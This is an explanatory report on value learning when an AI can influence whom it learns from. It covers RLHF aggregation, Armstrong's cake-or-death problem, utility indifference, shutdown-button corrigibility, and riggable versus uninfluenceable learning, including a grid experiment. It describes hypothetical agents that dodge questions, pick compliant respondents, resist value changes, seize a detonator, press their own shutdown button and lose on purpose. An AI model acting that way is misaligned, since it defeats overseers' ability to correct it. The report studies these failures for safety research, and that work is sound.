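# Value learning when an AI can influence the population it learns values from

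## How AI systems learn values from people, and what neutrality means here

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence in which the system infers its goals from people's answers, ratings or behaviour, instead of starting with a fixed goal. According to the online forum LessWrong, the proposal originated with Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 suggested giving an agent a pool of possible goals, each with a probability, and updating the probabilities as the agent gains experience. In the simpler version in everyday use, companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers and then train the chatbot to produce more of the kind those people preferred.

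A respondent is anyone whose answers, ratings or behaviour the system treats as evidence about values. The respondents may differ from the target population, the people whose values the system is supposed to learn. If the system can affect who the respondents are, by choosing whom to consult or driving some people away, it has some control over what it will learn. The values it ends up with may then depend as much on its own conduct as on anyone's opinions.

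### Why designers have a system learn values

Most goals worth having are very hard to write down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines an extremely capable machine whose only goal is to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, and if prohibitions are added one at a time, the machine can still use any harmful method they miss. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video, where nobody can write a formal rule that picks out cats but a program can learn to do it from labelled examples. Perhaps a program could learn what people value in a similar way. This hope depends on people being much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, a point that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) also stress in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

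The other motive is designers' reluctance to choose the values themselves. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, describes some designers who think it unfair to impose their own ethics on everyone else, and some who would rather not think about ethics and leave the question to society. Others expect a group to reach better answers than an individual, but Baum points out that this argument needs a standard of "better" that the group itself can't supply. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that learning from data doesn't remove the moral question, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data.

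AI systems usually learn what people value from one of three sources. A system can ask people directly, as in a survey or vote, or collect ratings or comparisons of its own outputs. It can also observe what people do and infer a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes according to what a person is trying to achieve. This third method is called inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour is plentiful, but as de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, people care about far more than their actions can show, so the system has to estimate the rest from a small sample.

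Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings to train a chatbot. Raters see a prompt with candidate responses and say which is better. Their judgements are often finer than that, but according to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), many major open-source projects reduce them to two or three grades and then, in effect, average them. Engineers use the results to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this is often an existing language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces the score. Training adjusts the scores until the gaps between them predict the raters' choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where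 $r$ is the score and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means a near-certain preference. The reward model then stands in for the raters. Further training changes the chatbot's policy (its rule for choosing actions in each situation, here its choice of responses) to raise the score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

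Any scheme that learns from more than one person involves three decisions, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

Having standing means being counted in the population whose values the scheme combines. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to go from its passengers. This design gives standing to the passengers but not to others affected by the car's pollution. A design also determines whether children, future generations, animals and AI systems have standing, even if the designer never considers them.

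Measurement is how the scheme finds out what each member values. Suppose one of the car's passengers is an environmentalist who happens to drive fast. The car will learn to speed if it records her driving, but to save energy if it gives her a questionnaire. Either result could be taken as her real view, and Baum sees no way for the designer to choose between them without making the kind of ethical judgement that learning from people was supposed to avoid.

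Aggregation is the rule that combines many people's values or votes into one result. One such rule is a majority vote, and another gives extra weight to people who feel strongly. RLHF also contains an aggregation rule, though engineers tend to think of the procedure as statistics. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, would. A response does well if raters prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, which favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. The voting method changes if engineers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, a step that can look like data cleaning. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests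 a response wins.

The system can't make these decisions itself, because it can't learn from anyone until they are made. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere first came about when men voted for it.

A person can have standing in principle while their values go unmeasured. A chatbot's designers may intend to serve everybody, but someone who gave up on it last year supplies no ratings. It therefore helps to have a separate term, respondent composition, for which people are among the respondents and in what proportions.

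Suppose an assistant can give criticism bluntly or gently, and six of its ten respondents prefer blunt criticism while four prefer gentle. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores the blunt response higher by $\ln(6/4)$, or about 0.41. If two people who prefer gentle criticism replace two who prefer blunt, the difference becomes $\ln(4/6)$, or about −0.41, and the gentle response wins. Replacing two respondents reversed the result, even though nobody changed their mind and the formula and number of respondents stayed the same.

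Training can turn this modest reversal into a drastic one. In Halpern and colleagues' ideal solution, the trained policy's probability for each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours responses with higher reward $r$. An assistant that was blunt half the time before training with $\beta = 10$ will afterwards be blunt about 98% of the time with the original ten people and about 2% of the time after the swap. Real raters differ in ways that make such swaps matter. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) found that judgements about fair content moderation vary with age, politics and education.

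### What neutrality means

In the cases ahead, neutrality means that a value learner may decide what to find out, just as a scientist may choose which experiment to run, but its own actions must not push the learned values in any direction, just as the scientist may not choose the result.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives this idea a formal version by starting from ordinary evidence. Take a geologist who thinks there is a 50% chance of oil under a field. Drilling will move her close to 0% or close to 100%. But before she drills, the average of where she might end up, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, has to be 50%. If she could foresee an average of 80%, she ought to be at 80% already. Armstrong asks for the same thing with values in place of oil and calls it "conservation of expected ethics":

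$$E\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big] = P(C(u))$$

Here $u$ is a candidate set of values, $C(u)$ is the claim that $u$ is the correct one, and $a$ is any action the learner can take. The left side is the learner's expected confidence in $u$ after acting, and the right side is its confidence now. If an assistant considers blunt and gentle equally likely to be correct, the equation holds when it consults someone who, as far as it can tell, is equally likely to say either. The equation fails if the assistant can choose between two panels whose verdicts it can already predict.

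Anyone who reasons consistently about facts has this property automatically, since the geologist's drill doesn't put oil in the ground. A value learner isn't guaranteed to have it, because its design may define the correct values as whatever the respondents say. Changing the respondents then changes what it is trying to estimate. Armstrong also notes that an agent already has some values while it is learning others, so it can have a stake in the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later called a learning process riggable if its expected result depends on the agent's policy, and uninfluenceable if the correct values depend only on facts outside the agent's control.

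Neutrality is desirable, but it doesn't ensure that a system learns the right values. A system that never learns anything is neutral, and so is one that learns the wrong values because, by chance, it sampled unrepresentative respondents.

Neutrality is also easy to confuse with representativeness, which means that the respondents resemble the target population. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls a pool of raters representative if it roughly tracks the population's demographic make-up, and diverse if it merely contains a wide range of people. If a learner draws ten people at random from a large population in which half prefer bluntness and half prefer gentleness, only about one draw in four will split five to five. The other draws will show a majority that the population doesn't have, even though the learner did nothing to influence the result. If the learner instead assembles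 fifty panels, each matching the census on age, sex and region, and keeps the one that leans furthest towards bluntness, that panel will pass a demographic check even though the learner has chosen its answer.

The importance of having representative raters depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that if raters only extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced. Such complaints are stronger if the raters supply evidence the designers lack, or have some authority of their own over the outcome.

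Voting theorists use "neutrality" in another sense, which this report calls neutrality between options. A voting rule has this property if swapping the names of two options on every ballot swaps their places in the result. Majority vote has it. It does not favour blunt over gentle, but its result would still have reversed when two of the ten respondents changed places. Neutrality between options therefore gives no protection against a learner that controls the list of voters.

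### Routes of influence

A learner, or someone acting through it, can intervene at almost any point between a person's coming into existence and the counting of that person's answer. The cases ahead follow these routes, roughly from the smallest interventions to the largest:

- Whether to ask. If a learner can predict an inconvenient answer, it may do better by its current values to leave the question alone.
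- Whom to ask. Where people disagree and one reply settles the matter, choosing the person means choosing the reply. A learner that only wants the most informative teacher is still selecting.
- Who stays. Unhappy users leave and take their ratings with them. Retention, the share of users who keep using a system and so keep supplying data from one round to the next, can differ from group to group.
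- Whose ratings pay. Some users are easier to please than others, and training can reward a chat model for working on them.
- Whom a survey samples, and who fakes a reply.
- Whom officials add to an electoral roll or remove from it.
- Who exists. Killing people or creating them changes what even a perfect census would find, a possibility that Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, treats as a form of manipulation.
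- What people become. The same respondents may give different answers after long contact with the system.

Comparing the respondents with the target population will detect some of the AI's influence. If dissatisfied users have left, the comparison should show that they are missing, provided someone recorded who they were. It fails if the target population itself has changed, because the remaining respondents will match the remaining population. It also fails if the same people are still there but their values have changed.

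### Deliberate, rewarded and unintended influence

The definition of neutrality covers only the effects of a learner's actions, but the learner's reasons for acting still matter to anyone who wants to prevent those effects.

Influence is deliberate when an agent picks an action because of how the action will affect the values it learns. To do this, the agent needs a model of the respondents and something like a plan. Armstrong lists what an advanced agent could try: asking certain people certain questions, waiting until a respondent is tired, wording a question ambiguously, and, at the extreme, using bribes or threats.

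Training can produce the same behaviour without a plan. Armstrong and colleagues point out that when a system learns its reward function while pursuing it, human feedback becomes a target of optimisation, and the system may exploit people's biases "even accidentally". Suppose that curt replies to critical users make those users leave, which raises the average rating. Training on the average rating will then favour curt replies to critics, even though nothing in the system represents their departure as a goal.

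Learned values can also drift without anyone planning it or any score rewarding it. For example, if an app runs badly on old phones, people who own them may stop using it, and the learned values shift if those people's values differ from other people's. This is also a failure of neutrality, because the system's own operation caused the shift. If the same people had left because they moved abroad, the learned values might have changed just as much, but the learner would not have caused the change.

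One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that driving people away no longer affected what the system learns. A deliberate manipulator that discovered this would lose that reason to do it. A habit learned in training would probably persist until someone retrained the system with a different reward. The app would keep losing people with old phones either way, until somebody noticed who was missing.

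## The cake-or-death problem and learners that prefer convenient answers

A value learner can influence what it learns just by leaving a question unasked. Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* (2012), a LessWrong post named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, isolates this choice by giving the learner only one person to ask. An agent's task is either to give people cake or to cause their deaths, and it considers the two equally likely. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, so death is the easier task. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer without penalty, and the programmer's answer settles the matter.

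Such an agent ought to ask. Whether it does depends on how it weighs its options.

### The decision formula

The post has the agent choose the action

$$\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \sum_{w\in W} p(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u\in U} u(w)\,p(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here $A$ is the set of the agent's possible actions and $e$ is the evidence it has seen. $W$ is the set of possible worlds, where a world covers everything that happens, including what the agent does and hears. The probability of world $w$ given evidence $e$ and action $a$ is $p(w\mid e,a)$. $U$ is the set of candidate utility functions, and $u(w)$ is the score that $u$ gives to world $w$. As before, $C(u)$ is the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function, so $p(C(u)\mid w)$ is the probability that $u$ is correct if the agent is in world $w$.

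The agent scores each world by every candidate, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is correct in that world, and adds up the weighted scores. It then averages these totals over worlds and takes the action with the highest average.

All the learning happens in the last term. In the simplest design, the cake function has probability 1 of being correct in any world where the programmer says "cake" and 0 in any world where he says "death". In a companion post, Dewey lists what a real system would also need: a way to represent every possible world and utility function, a decision on whether "correct" means true or merely believed by humans, and a method for adding one utility function to another.

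The example needs only three worlds. In $w_1$ the agent asks and hears "cake", in $w_2$ it asks and hears "death", and in $w_3$ it doesn't ask. One candidate gives one point for each cake, and the other gives one point for each death.

### Judging future actions by present values

An earlier version of the formula used $p(C(u)\mid e,a)$ instead of $p(C(u)\mid w)$. Because $p(C(u)\mid e,a)$ is the same in every world, an agent predicting what will happen if it asks keeps both candidates at 50%, even in the worlds where it has heard the answer.

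If the AI asks, then in $w_1$ it will bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5, and in $w_2$ it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The two worlds are equally likely, so asking has an expected value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths in either world, because it values them more than a cake, and the expected value is 1.5. It therefore causes the deaths without asking.

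The agent judges its future actions by its present values. After hearing "cake" it would be certain that baking was right, but its calculation counts the cake at only half its value. An agent with this fault will generally resist changes to its values, because its present values imply that its future self would pursue the wrong goals. Armstrong calls this the naive cake-or-death problem.

With the correct term back in place, the cake in $w_1$ counts as 1 and the deaths in $w_2$ count as 3. Asking is now worth $(1+3)/2 = 2$, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks and would give up as much as half a point to get the answer.

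### Foreseeing the answer

Now suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake", which rules out world $w_2$. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays in $w_3$, where its values are still split evenly, and causes three deaths, worth 1.5. So it again chooses not to ask, even though it is now using the correct formula.

The problem comes from the learning rule, which changes the agent's values when it hears the answer but not when it knows what the answer would be. An agent that can't predict its programmer behaves well under this rule, so in this case understanding people better makes the agent learn worse.

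The agent doesn't always avoid questions, because it favors whichever values are easiest to satisfy. If it could make three cakes or one death, and again foresaw the answer "cake", asking would be worth 3 points and not asking would be worth 1.5. It would then sacrifice up to 1.5 points to have someone say "cake". Armstrong notes that this sacrifice could include great harm to people.

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* objected that this depends on what counts as a world. Decision theorists often define a world as specifying what would happen under every strategy the agent might follow. Under that definition, the programmer's answer is a fact about the world whether or not anyone asks, so an agent that foresees the answer "cake" already knows that it should bake. The objection is in effect a proposed repair, and later work on uninfluenceable learning made a version of it precise.

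### Conservation of expected evidence

The geologist in the previous section couldn't play this trick with oil, and a line of algebra shows why. If an observation will come out as either $o$ or not-$o$, her average confidence in a hypothesis $h$ afterwards is

$$P(h\mid o)P(o)+P(h\mid \neg o)P(\neg o)=P(h\wedge o)+P(h\wedge\neg o)=P(h)$$

which is her confidence now. Strong evidence in one direction can still turn up, but as Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a small chance of it has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

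Applied to values, this is the "conservation of expected ethics" from the previous section. An agent that is 90% sure it will hear "cake" should already be 90% confident that cake is right. Asking then has a 90% chance of raising its confidence by ten percentage points and a 10% chance of lowering it by ninety. An agent certain that it will hear "cake" should already be certain that cake is right, so it will bake one cake whether or not it asks, and it gains nothing by not asking.

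The agent that keeps quiet isn't breaking the laws of probability, though, as Armstrong explained in *Conservation of expected moral evidence, clarified* (2014). His example is a child who wants a cookie, suspects that any parent would forbid it, and so takes it without asking. Suppose the child values leaving the cookie at 0, taking it without having heard a ban at 1, and taking it after a ban at −1. Those are perfectly consistent values, and taking the cookie unasked is the best way to satisfy them. (A commenter thought that real children may just expect a milder punishment if nobody has said no.)

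Unlike the oil, the cookie's wrongness is under the child's control, because asking makes it wrong. A designer who wants conservation to hold for values therefore has to build it in, by making the agent treat the right values as independent of its own decisions.

Even an agent that satisfies the conservation equation can prefer not to learn something about what is moral. In Armstrong's 2015 paper, the agent can make cake or death, three of whichever is easier or one of the other, but it doesn't yet know which is easier. It will find out before acting and then make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the moral task is the harder one, it would make one of the right thing, worth 1, so it would rather not be told. The information would leave its confidence in cake and in death at 50% each, so the conservation equation holds. But its confidence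 that cake is moral if cake is easier would drop from 50% to zero.

Armstrong closes the gap by requiring conservation given any fact $h$:

$$E\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

An agent can therefore benefit from manipulating what it learns if it judges its future actions by its present values, or if its actions predictably change its values, either overall or given some fact. An agent with neither flaw won't avoid learning when it gives up nothing by learning, and will still seek answers that help it decide well. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent, and suspected that requiring the absence of both flaws might be too strict to be useful.

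### Paying the agent to change its values

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) considers a cruder design, in which someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. A capable AI responds by seizing the explosives or the person. The paper proposes adjusting the AI's utility function so that the AI gains nothing from preventing the explosion.

Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) extends this to changes of values, and explains it with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation. She thinks money does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. If someone else gives the foundation £9, she can send her £10 to Oxfam, which she values like £1 to the foundation, and come out exactly even. An AI's designers can make the payment in utility. When the agent changes from utility function $u$ to $v$, its overall utility $U$ changes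 as follows:

$$u + C\ \longrightarrow\ v - E(v\mid u\to v) + E(u\mid u\to u) + C$$

$C$ collects the constants left over from earlier changes. The agent receives $E(u\mid u\to u)$, what it would have expected to achieve by its old values had the change failed, as compensation, and loses $E(v\mid u\to v)$, what it expects to achieve by its new values. The design gives the change a very small chance of failing so that the first expectation is well defined.

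The subtraction has to use the new values. If it used the old ones, as the deal with the donor suggests, an agent offered $v = u - 10$ would behave exactly as before and lose ten points, so it would resist the change. If offered $v = u + 10$, it would sacrifice up to ten points to get the change.

In the cake example, the agent expects a value of 1.5 under its current mixture of values if it doesn't ask. If it asks and hears "cake", it gets $1-1+1.5=1.5$. If it hears "death", it gets $3-3+1.5=1.5$. Foreseeing the answer no longer helps, because every answer is worth the same. The constants also don't distort what the agent does next, since baking is still the best action for an agent told "cake".

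Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a case closer to an AI choosing its own respondents. A robot at a concert hands wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Humans check one guest in a hundred and penalise mistakes. The robot expects about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. Adding a compensating term when the robot moves from the door to the bar cancels whatever it stood to gain from extra wristbands. The robot then judges ages as well as it can, and still serves whoever has a wristband.

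### What an indifferent agent won't do

The same correction removes the agent's reason to want an answer. Before compensation, asking an unpredictable programmer was worth 2 and not asking was worth 1.5. Afterwards both are worth 1.5, so the agent won't ask if doing so has any downside by its current values.

Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* (2017) makes this point with a graph, which can be reconstructed for cake or death. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that cake is right. If it will learn the answer before acting, it expects $p\times 1+(1-p)\times 3$, or $3-2p$. If it won't, it expects the larger of $p$ and $3(1-p)$. The gap between these amounts is its reason to learn. But $3-2p$ also falls as $p$ rises, which gives the agent a reason to push the answer towards death. Indifference replaces both curves with the same flat line, so both reasons disappear. Armstrong tried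 to find an added reward that would remove the slope and keep the gap, but reported that he couldn't get it to work.

A commenter asked why one couldn't rescale the utility functions so that the best achievable score is always 1. This works in the original example, where each death would count for a third of a point, but the scales would need adjusting every time the agent's prospects changed. Suppose its options shrink to one cake or one death, and it foresees the answer "death". With the old scales, asking has an expected utility of 1/3 and baking a cake without asking has 1/2, so the agent again avoids the question.

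An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the means of correcting it. In *Corrigibility*, which Armstrong co-wrote, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analyse an agent with a shutdown button and a compensating term. If this agent writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button. They credit Armstrong's version with avoiding this failure, but Armstrong concedes that his agent might let its value-updating machinery decay or build helpers that lack it. His theorem supports the concession, since an agent that purely maximises $u$ until the change has no use for the machinery that causes the change. It would even burn flour it will need tomorrow for a tiny gain today. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise admit that an agent would lose nothing by deleting their correction.

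The version that Soares and colleagues study also has a stranger fault. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it can also build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The agent then expects 10 points if the button isn't pressed, since that happens only on heads, and the compensation for a press rises to 10 to match. It builds the arm because it then expects 10 points either way. The value-learning equivalent would be an agent that arranges to receive new values whenever it is doing badly by its old ones. The paper suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but describes the neglect of the button as harder to fix.

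Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later proposal, causal indifference, which evaluates each plan as though the agent could not affect the human's instruction. The agent then prepares for every instruction without trying to influence which one arrives. It still has no reason to make sure that the human is well informed, so it can let the programmer say "cake" without telling him that the flour is contaminated.

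Armstrong responds to such complaints by proposing to add a desire to learn as a separate, adjustable part. *Proper value learning through indifference* argues that an AI with a strong built-in urge to improve its values would be dangerous, because nobody knows what methods it would use. Adding the desire upsets the balance, but Armstrong expects that designers could at least measure by how much. That seems right, but designers would still have to choose how much manipulation to accept for a given amount of curiosity.

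### Whether words are evidence or commands

Readers of *Proper value learning through indifference* also worried that an indifferent agent would let a saboteur rewrite its values. Armstrong replied that the agent would accept changes only through the approved procedure, such as certain conversations with certain people, and resist all others. He considered corruption or error among those people a human problem that AI design can't always solve. Another reader pointed out that the agent doesn't satisfy conservation, because it keeps serving its old values today even if it knows it will value cake tomorrow. Armstrong agreed, and said he had settled for an agent that doesn't care about the change.

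A more basic objection was that this machinery is unnecessary. An ordinary probabilistic agent could treat people's words as evidence of what they want. If it had bullied someone into saying "death", it would know that the bullying explained the word, so it would learn nothing about the person's wishes. Armstrong answered that nobody had a good rule for learning values this way, and that a bad one could be disastrous. For example, if the rule says that something is bad only when a human says so, an agent can stop it from ever becoming bad by killing all the humans. The objector thought this was a reason to fix the rule. Another commenter defended indifference as a stopgap for early systems, since designers can identify what a programmer types long before they can define what he really wants.

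Treating words as evidence removes the reason to corrupt them, but only if the agent knows what they are evidence for. Soares and colleagues imagine designers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

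## A child who chooses which parent to ask

In the cake or death example, the agent could only ask its one programmer or keep quiet. An agent with two people to ask can also choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on riggable and uninfluenceable learning, give the example of a child who can't decide between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal, because a child who adopts it will score 10 by a banker's standards, while a child who adopts medicine will score only 1 by a doctor's.

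If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing a parent. It doesn't have to lie to anyone or change anyone's mind, and it obeys the parent it asks.

### What counts as learning

A history is a complete record of what the agent did and observed. The child has four possible histories: $MB$ (it asked its mother and heard "banker"), $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. A learning process, written $\rho$, is a rule that takes a history and gives each candidate reward function a probability. If $R_B$ rewards becoming a banker and $R_D$ rewards becoming a doctor, the child's rule is

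$$P(R_B\mid MB,\rho)=P(R_B\mid FB,\rho)=1,\qquad P(R_D\mid MD,\rho)=P(R_D\mid FD,\rho)=1$$

This definition is broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, describes an AI that writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier, and then takes what it wrote as the truth. This also counts as a learning process under the definition. Armstrong and colleagues therefore add two conditions that a well-behaved process should meet.

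One is that the process be unriggable, meaning that the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected result. Let $\xi$ be the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible worlds before it acts. Under a policy $\pi$, the expected result is

$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid \pi,\xi)\sum_{R} P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The inner sum is an average of reward functions, which is itself a reward function. For example, an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ gives each outcome the average of its two scores. The process is unriggable if the whole expression is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point the agent might reach, and riggable otherwise. This is the conservation condition from the previous sections, applied to averages of reward functions.

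The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. There must be some rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given only the world $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The history now matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. A world here includes what each parent would say if the child asked, even if the child never does. The commenter proposed the same repair for cake or death.

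### Three pairs of parents

The four possible worlds are $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, with the mother's answer first. The child's rule stays the same throughout, but whether it passes either test depends on the child's beliefs about its parents.

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, so that $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ each have probability 1/2. The process is then uninfluenceable, because $\eta$ can make banking correct in $\mu_{BB}$ and medicine correct in $\mu_{DD}$. Asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

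Now suppose that the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", so that each world has probability 1/4. Whichever parent the child asks, it will hear "banker" half the time, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues show using $\mu_{BD}$, where the mother favours banking and the father medicine. After asking its mother and hearing "banker", the child could be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, and it is certain that banking is correct. An average of two probabilities can only be 1 if both are 1, so banking must be correct in $\mu_{BD}$. After asking its father and hearing "doctor", the child could be in $\mu_{DD}$ or $\mu_{BD}$ and is certain of medicine, so medicine must be correct in $\mu_{BD}$ too. No rule $\eta$ can satisfy both requirements, so when the parents disagree, there is no correct answer until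 the child chooses which parent to ask.

Finally, if the child is certain that it is in $\mu_{BD}$, asking its mother always produces $R_B$ and asking its father always produces $R_D$. The process is riggable, and Armstrong and colleagues say it hardly deserves to be called learning.

In general, the child hears "banker" from its mother with probability $P(\mu_{BB})+P(\mu_{BD})$ and from its father with probability $P(\mu_{BB})+P(\mu_{DB})$. The process is therefore unriggable exactly when the two kinds of disagreement, $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$, are equally likely. It is uninfluenceable only when both are impossible.

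### What an unriggable process still allows

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the correct reward function depends only on the world, then the expected result is the average over worlds, weighted by the prior, and the policy drops out:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)P(\mu\mid h,\xi)=\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid\xi)\,P(R\mid\eta,\mu)$$

The converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every history, as long as one may enlarge the set of possible worlds. An agent that maximises expected reward will behave identically under the two processes. For the coin-flip parents, one such counterpart makes these reward functions correct:

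$$\mu_{BB}:\ \tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D\qquad \mu_{DD}:\ \tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B\qquad \mu_{BD},\,\mu_{DB}:\ \tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$$

If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it averages the reward functions for $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, which gives exactly $R_B$. Oddly, though, when both parents recommend banking, the "correct" goal includes actively avoiding medicine, which neither of them asked for.

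A follow-up post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, describes a more natural counterpart, a "ghost" scenario with only two worlds. In one world the child hears "banker" whichever parent it asks, and in the other it always hears "doctor". If the probabilities of these worlds match the chances of hearing each answer from the real parents, the child can't tell the scenarios apart by asking one question. But the post points out that only the uninfluenceable version, the ghost scenario, is stable under new information. Suppose the child learns that its mother would say "banker". In the ghost scenario, its father would say so too, so the choice of parent still doesn't affect the answer. With independent parents, asking the mother is now worth 10 points and asking the father is worth 5.5 on average, so the process has become riggable. A process can therefore be unriggable just because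 the learner doesn't yet know something.

An unriggable process can go badly wrong even without extra information. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it wants black to win if it plays white and white to win if it plays black. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

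The stricter rule in Armstrong's 2015 paper, which requires conservation given any fact, would forbid the swap. Given that the coin lands heads, swapping changes the probability that white should win from 1 to 0. Choosing a parent by coin flip fails the same test, because given that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent determines the answer. In a reply to Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with treatment effects. An unriggable process is like a treatment that may help some patients and harm others but has no effect on average, while an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient.

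### Paying for the preferred answer

Suppose that asking the mother now costs one point, whichever career the child ends up with, and that the parents are known to disagree. The child judges each plan by the reward function it will have at the end:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

Asking its mother is worth $10-1=9$ and asking its father is worth 1, so the child asks its mother. But asking its father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by a banker's standards, and 1 instead of 0 by a doctor's. Anyone with a settled view about the child's career, whatever it was, would therefore have told it to ask its father. The child gives up a point because asking its mother changes which standard applies, and by the same reasoning it would accept any penalty below nine points.

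Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means picking a policy that is guaranteed to do worse than some alternative under every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this. A process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling keeps the structure of the learning rule but changes which goal each answer stands for. So a riggable learner doesn't always waste reward (the child didn't before the penalty). Whether it does depends on which goals it is learning about.

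In any riggable process, there is a point at which two actions lead to different expected reward functions. To construct the bad case, the proof relabels the reward functions so that the first action scores one point less than the second under every candidate. The relabelling also ensures that the first action leads to a reward function under which the agent scores 1, while the second leads to one under which it scores 0. The agent therefore takes the first action, even though the second scores higher under every reward function it could have learned.

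With this result, designers can criticise a learner without first agreeing on the right values. If a system sacrifices reward with certainty, it has acted badly by every candidate set of values.

### Robots that ask their parents

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the family on a small grid to see whether ordinary training would produce such behaviour. A robot starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money to the north is worth 10 points under $R_B$, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 point under $R_D$. Reaching either object ends the episode, and each move subtracts 0.1 points. The first parent the robot visits determines its goal. If it visits neither, it treats the two goals as equally likely.

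The researchers trained the robots with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error, and ran each setup 1,000 times. They compared a standard robot, which uses the child's rule, with a "counterfactual" robot, which takes the correct goal to be whatever its mother would say if it went to her. They also treated the mother's answer as correct when measuring both robots' true rewards.

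| What the robot believes about its parents | What the standard robot does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual robot's reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Visits its father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
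| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Visits its father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

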